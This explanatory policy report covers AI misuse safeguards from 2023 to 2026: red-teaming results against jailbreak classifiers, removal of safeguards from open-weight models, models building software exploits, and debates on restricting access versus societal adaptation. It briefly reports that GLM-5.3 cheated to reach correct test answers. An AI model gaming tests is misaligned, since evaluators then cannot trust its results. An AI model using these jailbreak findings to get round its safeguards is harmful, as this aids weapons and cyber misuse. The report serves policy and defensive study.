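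AISI compared how long experts took to get past the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. On the later one, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expected that a novice would take far longer. The comparison covers only two systems, which may have come from different developers, so it is better evidence of what strong safeguards can do than of progress across the industry.

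Anthropic's results from January 2026 looked better still. It had tested a new version of its *Constitutional Classifiers* by paying people to seek detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight. The table compares the new version with three earlier designs.

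| Classifier design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 4 |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | about 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | 0 |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | about 198,000 | 0 |

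Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the January 2026 version without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. This version also needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the first design to check requests and answers together.

The absence of universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it seems from the number of hours of testing. Testers found about one universal jailbreak for every 174,000 attempts against the oldest design. At that rate, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts, if attempts were independent. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and the classifiers protected different Claude models. The steady fall in vulnerabilities across all four designs is more convincing evidence than the absence of universal jailbreaks in the last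 one.

Paid testers may also miss jailbreaks that other experts can find. In 569,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The advantage soon moved back towards the testers. In February 2026 AISI announced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in April, according to CNAS, it found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had described the model as having the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI's experts had needed seven hours in 2025, but the tests covered different systems, and AISI had new ways of attacking them by 2026, so the two figures do not show whether safeguards had improved.

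For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. It planned to keep testing after release, and to reproduce each reported jailbreak, take measures against it and test again. These plans suggest that OpenAI did not expect its patches to be permanent.

### Whether temporary fixes are worth making

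This record suggests that developers may be unable to stop jailbreaks. Shawn Shan, a University of Chicago researcher who works on ways to trick AI models, told Science News Explores in *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots* that nobody can really predict how attackers will respond to a patch. Developers have to block every method that works, because an attacker needs only one. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which supports this view.

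Even an imperfect safeguard can stop someone who gives up after an hour. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager or a novice criminal, though probably not for an organised gang or a government. Searching for a vulnerability also leaves traces that a developer can monitor. Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, and at that pace the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability would mean more than 3,400 requests. A developer who monitors accounts therefore has many chances to step in, unless the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts.

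A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. When Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Attackers therefore may not get the model's full ability. The loss depends on the attack, however, and AISI's jailbreaks appear to have reduced accuracy only slightly.

The main weakness of the argument that jailbreaks now take more effort is that only the first person has to make that effort. Once an expert posts a universal jailbreak online, other people can copy it in minutes. This is why AISI's test of the earlier system was so quick. The seven-hour figure measures how hard it is to discover a jailbreak, and is little guide to how hard it is to use a published one. Quick patches help even if they do not last, because they force people who copy jailbreaks to look for new ones.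 The 2023 fix to GPT-3.5 blocked most of the popular jailbreaks, but only after some had been available for months.

How much a delay helps also depends on the crime. Peng and colleagues argue that quick patches work best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. Blocking a jailbreak stops a scammer who relies on it every day, but someone who needed only a few answers about a weapon can keep them after the patch. Safeguards against that kind of misuse therefore have to work the first time.

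Developers have put their strongest safeguards where a single failure could do the most harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI found the same gap when it compared the two kinds of request on a single model. It explains that some extra layers of monitoring cover only one subject, and that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

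AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the work a company puts into building and testing them, so better models alone will not close these gaps. It compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance.

This evidence suggests that fixes make it meaningfully harder to misuse the best-defended closed models for weapons-related requests, at least for people without expert help. The evidence is much weaker for scams, malware and other common crimes, where testers have often needed only minutes to get around the fixes. None of these studies measured how many real offenders gave up, so the effect on actual crime is still a guess. AISI argues for strong safeguards because they give people time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap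 and widely available. There is less time to prepare if people can get the same help from a less protected model.

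## 2023 to 2026: why fixing one chatbot does not stop a capability from spreading

Some critics of developers' fixes make an argument that does not depend on jailbreaks at all. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic produced a patch that nobody could get around, people would soon be able to get the same help from another model. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A patch changes only the product of the developer who makes it.
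2. Other developers' models gain the same ability over time.
3. Some of those developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy the models and remove their safeguards.
4. The ability therefore stays available to a determined user, whatever the first developer does.

Fixing one chatbot nearly always leaves other developers' chatbots unchanged. When Anthropic retrains a classifier, for example, DeepSeek's models stay as they were. A fix can even miss other products from the same company. Early on, sellers on forums offered access to an OpenAI model without ChatGPT's restrictions. Developers can warn each other about a jailbreak, but each still has to make its own fix, and some offenders already use several models.

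Premises 2 and 3 are about capability diffusion, the spread of an AI ability from the few who had it first to many others. They need more evidence, because the argument matters little in practice if that spread takes decades.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the spread of capabilities to the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify pictures from a standard collection with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of almost fourfold a year for the picture classifier and, on Mosaic's figure, about threefold a year for GPT-3.

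Costs fall because chips perform more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result. A developer that spends *i* dollars gets *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) calculations, where *f*ₕ depends on the price of hardware. Those calculations produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on the quality of the algorithms. Pilz and colleagues combine the two steps into one function, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which they call compute efficiency. Compute efficiency is rising, so the same money buys a better model each year.

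More efficient training has two effects. Under the access effect, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, a developer that spends the same amount gets a better model than before. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a particular new ability. As efficiency improves, the large company gets the ability first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual, by which time the large company's models can do far more.

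The simplest version of this theory assumes that everyone's budget stays the same and that everyone benefits equally from new techniques. In practice, the leading companies have doubled their training spending about every two years and increasingly keep their best techniques secret, both of which help them stay ahead. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

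A performance ceiling has the opposite effect. Once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, further improvement adds little, and developers with less money can catch up completely. Programs that read handwritten digits reached this point in the early 2000s. Some kinds of misuse may have a low ceiling too. If a model already writes phishing emails that read like genuine ones, a criminal gains little from a better model, even if the best closed models are still improving.

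### A worked example of falling costs

Suppose a company spends $100 million to train the first model with some new ability, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows what a rival would need to spend, and how much effective computing the first company could buy with another $100 million. Effective computing counts better algorithms as well as extra calculations.

| Years after the first model | Cost of matching it | Effective computing for $100 million, compared with the start |
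|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 times |
| 1 | $33 million | 3 times |
| 2 | $11 million | 9 times |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27 times |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 81 times |
| 4.2 | $1 million | 100 times |

If the cost of matching a $100 million model falls by a factor of three each year, a rival with $10 million can match it after about 2.1 years, and a rival with $1 million after about 4.2 years. By the end of those 4.2 years, the first company can buy 100 times as much effective computing with its original budget, or about 430 times as much if it has also doubled its spending every two years. This does not make its new model 100 or 430 times as capable, because each extra unit of computing usually improves a model by less than the last.

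The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The rival with $1 million would wait 6.6 years if the cost halved each year, and two years if it fell tenfold each year. A threefold annual fall is close to the historical examples above, but those are from before 2023.

On these assumptions, a developer's safeguards would protect against people with $1 million for about four years, which would be a long time to prepare. But the example assumes that everyone has to train their own model, and most people who misuse AI don't train one.

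### Published weights and copied answers

In the example, a second developer with $30 million can match the first model after about 1.1 years. If it publishes the weights, everyone else only has to pay to use the model. The rival with $1 million then gets the ability about three years earlier than it otherwise would, and someone with a few thousand dollars, who could never have trained the model, can rent a server to run it.

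A developer can also save money by training its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. If distillation cut the computing needed to a quarter, matching the first model would cost $25 million instead of $100 million. The second developer could then start as soon as it had collected enough answers, instead of waiting 1.1 years. The first developer can make this harder by watching for accounts that collect answers in bulk, or prevent it by keeping the model to itself. Pilz and colleagues warn that a rival company or a government could take a third shortcut by stealing the model's weights.

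Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer loses the options it would have with a closed model, such as improving a classifier or withdrawing the model. Lawful users benefit from this permanence because they can rely on a model that its developer can't change or discontinue.

Removing the safeguards on a published model takes little effort. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. CAISI tested the model with its refusal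 training in place, but a criminal running a copy could remove that training.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they have an interest in the result. AISI likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

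Premise 3 is therefore true at present, but it depends on what a few companies decide. Meta became known in this field for its open-weight Llama models, yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. The Chinese company Alibaba has also kept some of its stronger models closed. Keeping models closed slows the spread of an ability only if every capable developer does it, because one published model is enough to make the ability widely available.

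### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The theory explains why others catch up, but not how long they take. Epoch AI compares models using its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as coding, mathematics and scientific knowledge. Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch estimates how hard each test is from the models that took several. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B help place both on the same scale.

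Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 briefly matched the best closed model in 2024. Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI (2026) also found that the gap closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

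In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random selections of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

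This is a generous standard, since a model can be behind in 95% of the recalculations and still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of eight points also suggests a longer delay, about seven months at 14 points of progress a year. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

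In October 2026 Epoch AI measured open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity separately, using an index it had built from about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Several other groups have made similar measurements. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model was nearly seven months behind. Lyptus Research put the lag in cyber capabilities at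 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
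| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The data support a lag of roughly four to seven months in 2026 but no clear trend. Epoch's three figures rise from three months to seven, but Epoch changed its method between October 2025 and May 2026, and four months is within the range of its earlier estimate. The October 2026 figure also covers a different ability. AISI's measurements suggest a narrowing lag, since it had found a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Even seven months is much shorter than the 4.2 years in the worked example, mainly because well-funded companies train the best open-weight models and then give them away.

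Epoch can only include closed models with enough public results, and companies sometimes hold back their best ones, so the true gap between closed and open-weight models may be larger than the benchmarks show. An average over many tests is also a poor guide to a particular kind of misuse, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. None of these groups measured a lag for making sexualised images or for help with biological weapons. The index also doesn't account for safeguards. An open-weight model that answers a criminal's request is more useful to the criminal than a higher-scoring closed model that refuses it.

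### The falling price of using a model

Anyone who wants to misuse a published model still has to run it, but running it is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

The paper also cites earlier estimates, which vary widely. In one, costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about threefold on another. In a second, they fell between tenfold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. These estimates are for the price of using a model, so they should not replace the threefold fall in training costs in the worked example.

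Open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so someone running their own copy of an open-weight model on rented computers might pay more or less.

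Some open-weight models run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best of these were a year or less behind the leading models on several tests. The most capable open-weight models are too large for a home computer, and CAISI used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. A determined user with a modest budget can therefore either rent computers to run a model about half a year behind the leading ones or run an older model privately at home.

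### Objections to the argument

Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models. Pilz and colleagues expected this because the companies that spend the most usually discover new abilities first. In AISI's cyber tests, the most capable models have always been closed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Epoch judged it a major advance. When CAISI tested how far models could exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

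The data support this objection, and it gives developers of leading models a good reason to maintain strong safeguards, because for a few months theirs may be the only ones that matter for a new ability. But GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview was announced, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. There may also be exceptions in biology, where Pilz and colleagues note that some specialised models need relatively little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. Building a dangerous model of this kind would not require a huge budget.

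Open-weight models may also be weaker in practice than their scores on public tests suggest. Epoch says that they tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to Claude Opus 4.8's 87% on a public test of fixing software problems, and 42% to 61% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

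Test results can mislead in other ways. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach some of its correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In separate tests, Irregular also recorded successful multi-stage attacks. AISI thinks its own results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

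The best evidence that these models can do real damage comes from an experiment on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, often publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some of these fixes. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working exploits for six recent releases. Each cost about $1,000 in computing. An attacker could have used them to steal files and saved passwords from someone who opened a malicious web page in one of those versions.

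GLM-5.3 had an easier task than finding unknown flaws, because each fix shows where the problem is. The researchers did not attack real users, but the experiment used current software with about 200 million users. Open-weight models are probably weaker than their public scores suggest, but a model half a year behind the best can still be good enough for a serious crime. If the price of this work fell tenfold in a year, an exploit that cost $1,000 in October 2026 would cost about $100 a year later.

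Many crimes need more than information. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Pilz and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could stop someone even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so these results are poor evidence that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

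This objection is strong for biological weapons but weak for other kinds of misuse. A model can produce a complete sexualised image of a real person, which does harm as soon as someone shares it. An exploit is nearly ready to use, although the attacker still has to get it to a victim and make use of whatever it steals. A scammer still needs a way to receive the money. A published model matters more when fewer steps remain after it has done its part, and AI agents that carry out long tasks are reducing the number of steps left in hacking.

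Finally, defenders of safeguards can accept this argument and still hold that a delay of a few months is worth having. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By its account, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before criminals had access to a similar model. Unlike most safeguards, repairing these flaws still protects users after another model catches up. But users are protected only once the software's maker fixes a flaw and they install the update, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime.

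Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

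The value of a delay therefore depends on whether anyone can use it to reduce the harm. Four to seven months may be enough for a large software company to repair its most serious flaws, but probably not for a hospital to replace old equipment. The target of a sexualised image can do almost nothing to prepare during a delay. The diffusion argument is right that a fix to one chatbot cannot keep an ability from determined people for long, but the fix is still useful because it can stop people who won't look for another model and gives everyone else a limited time to restrict access to the ability or prepare for its spread.

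## 2023 to 2026: restricting access or preparing society

Governments and developers can respond to the spread of a dangerous ability in two main ways. They can restrict access, for instance by controlling who gets the most capable models or the chips that run them. They can also help society adapt, by making changes that reduce the harm from an ability people already have. Few writers on the subject completely reject either approach. They disagree about how long restrictions can work, what drawbacks they have, and whether society can adapt fast enough without them.

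### Where misuse can be interrupted

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sorts policies by the stage of misuse at which they act, and calls the sequence of stages the Misuse Chain. Someone who wants to do harm with AI first needs the means, which often include things besides a model, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. The misuse then harms people, and afterwards the police, companies and lawmakers can respond.

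Policies at the first stage limit what people can do. A developer can filter a model's answers or check its customers' identities, a government can control exports of AI chips, and a chemical supplier can screen orders. At the second stage, a social media platform can label or remove fake images, and a company can screen out phishing emails. The third stage includes punishing offenders and closing the gaps they used. In 2019, for example, a Harvard student used the language model GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments added tests to keep out automated users.

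Societies deal with most crime at the later stages, when the police and courts can see what a person did. A developer has much less information and often can't establish a user's intent. Anderljung and Hazell therefore regard limits on capabilities as a blunt tool. They think such limits are justified when later measures don't work well enough, the possible harm is large, and the limit can target misuse without preventing many good uses.

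Chemical weapons fit the first two conditions well. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could also design poisons. It ran on an old laptop and within hours listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. If people could use such programs only through a developer's service, the developer could block highly toxic results and approve exceptions for legitimate research. But the researchers had built theirs from public data and software, so other people could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell still see value in reducing the number of people who can do this, though they think controls on making the chemicals probably matter more.

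Phishing fits the third condition poorly because a fraudulent email can look like ordinary marketing. A model that refused to write one would also refuse many legitimate requests. Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests and making AI-written text easier to trace, which would have little effect on honest users. Tools for tracing text were weak at the time. An OpenAI detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

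### Weighing misuse against good uses

Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off between preventing misuse and losing good uses as the product of two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of good uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a good use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught good use)

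Multiplying them gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value it destroys. A restriction does more good than harm if the result is above 1.

At its starting setting, the hypothetical classifier described earlier blocked about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. If each block completely prevents the request's harm or benefit, the classifier is worth using when the average harmful request would do at least 53 times as much harm as the average harmless one would do good.

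The spread of capabilities affects the last part of the formula, the effect on a caught misuse. If half of the blocked offenders get the same help from an open-weight model, the classifier prevents only half as much harm, and the threshold rises from 53 to about 105. If nine in ten do, the threshold rises to about 526. The case for a restriction can therefore weaken as other models catch up, even if the restriction works as well as before. Nobody has reliable figures for the average harm of a misuse or the average value of a good use, so the formula is better for showing what a decision depends on than for making the decision.

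### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for much stronger controls to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting models that could help them make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They call this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

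They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in the second group. An engineered virus could spread long before anyone had a vaccine. Power and water systems may run outdated software for years or decades because operators can't interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. An attacker has to find only one flaw the operator missed.

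Their plan has three layers of protection:

1. **Chips.** Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that names each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. Chips could also be built to switch themselves off in a forbidden country.
2. **Weights.** Developers would guard their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, though Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.
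3. **Models in use.** Developers would combine trained refusals, filters and identity checks, and governments would test them. The law would presume that a developer was partly responsible if someone used its model to cause severe harm.

The plan is most convincing for biological weapons, where a single failure could kill a great many people and nobody can recall published weights. Chip controls are less convincing as a defence against terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the computing used to train a model has a correlation above 95% with its performance, which is a good reason to think chip controls can limit who trains the leading models. But a terrorist who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it, so the plan depends heavily on persuading every capable developer not to publish its weights.

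In practice this would take an agreement between the United States and China, where companies such as Z.ai train some of the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to see an interest in keeping these abilities from terrorists, as the United States did when it helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Chan proposes common rules on what models may help with, so that offenders can't turn to models from whichever country has the weaker safeguards. In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon warns that AI will be harder to control than nuclear technology, because computers and biological laboratories don't have large, distinctive sites that inspectors can easily find. Qi Haotian objects to broad limits on the spread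 of AI, partly because they could hold back poorer countries.

### Three kinds of adaptation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that restrictions will become less effective over time, and they present adaptation as a complement to them. Anderljung, the senior author, had helped make the case for restrictions a year earlier.

Restricting access is getting harder, partly because the cost of training is falling. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise smaller and smaller groups, and eventually perhaps private citizens. Some developers will leave out safeguards because safeguards make their products worse, and some countries will let them. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did within a week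 of being offered to selected researchers.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore look at what happens after an ability has spread. Someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can intervene before the use (avoidance), before the initial harm (defence) or before the wider effects (remedy). They illustrate all three with a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, deceptive messages tailored to particular people. In one version, the criminal wants secret designs from an arms manufacturer to sell to a foreign government.

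Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details private, and the authorities can make the threat of punishment credible enough to deter criminals.

Defence means stopping the emails from working when the criminal sends them anyway. The company can train its staff to recognise phishing and install software that warns them about suspicious messages. It can also let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

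Remedy limits the damage once the criminal has the files. If the company has put false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be sure which designs to trust. The company's own government can also make working for the foreign one less attractive to engineers, since documents are often of limited use without people who know how to apply them.

None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails, and most would help just as much if a person had written them. They also leave honest users free to use the model. But they require work from every organisation that might be attacked, whereas a single developer can restrict a model. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations and do not estimate how well they would work. They also acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking, for example, after its dangers were widely understood.

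Some policies can be classed as either restriction or adaptation. Anderljung and Hazell count limits on dangerous chemicals as a restriction on capabilities, because an attacker needs the chemicals as well as a model. Under the later framework, the same limits are a form of avoidance, which is a form of adaptation. People who disagree about whether to restrict AI models can therefore support many of the same policies.

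### Adaptation buffers

Whether adaptation can work depends on how much time there is for it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, took up this question in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready, but she disagrees that long-term nonproliferation is the answer.

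Toner's main reason is that controls can target either the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, or a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. Frontier models need huge computing clusters, which governments can find and regulate. But a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, so a government that wants to contain it has to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

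Toner suggests that governments instead treat the time between an ability's first appearance in the leading models and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, they know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and invest in vaccines that work against many strains. She is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

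Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the wide release of a new ability, which Toner supports if the delay is limited. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

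Toner admits that a buffer might be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more capable. This is a serious problem for her proposal, because the measured lag of open-weight models in 2026 was roughly half a year. Six months is enough to buy masks, but probably not to develop a universal flu vaccine or replace a water company's control systems. Most of the measures on her list would have to start on the basis of a forecast, and governments are often reluctant to spend heavily on a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

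### Extraordinary intervention and nuclear controls

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI at Princeton University, put more weight on the costs of restriction. In a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that the dangers of AI justify extraordinary regulation. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary if it:

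- acts on harms that people expect instead of harms that have occurred, particularly when less restrictive alternatives exist;
- limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools could be misused;
- bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention doesn't need all three features to count, but the more it has, the stronger the justification Kapoor and Narayanan would demand. By these criteria, they consider export controls on chips modest and a licensing system for releasing models drastic.

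They accept that nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable. Enforcement took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was easier because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To contain an AI capability, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed models, and perhaps the publication of research. It might need to do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

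The essay presents the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software as a warning. Officials feared that the software would protect criminals, so the government limited exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

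Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When harmful programs began spreading across the early internet, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, defenders have made good use of freely available tools that find flaws far faster than a person can.

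Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's adjustment was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. A comparable period of attacks with biological weapons would be intolerable, so the internet's history is less reassuring for such threats. Like Pilz and colleagues, they answer that governments can control the materials and equipment that an attacker would still need. But they also say that the US government has done little to build resilience so far, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which is much harder than restricting a few companies.

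### Restrictions that buy time

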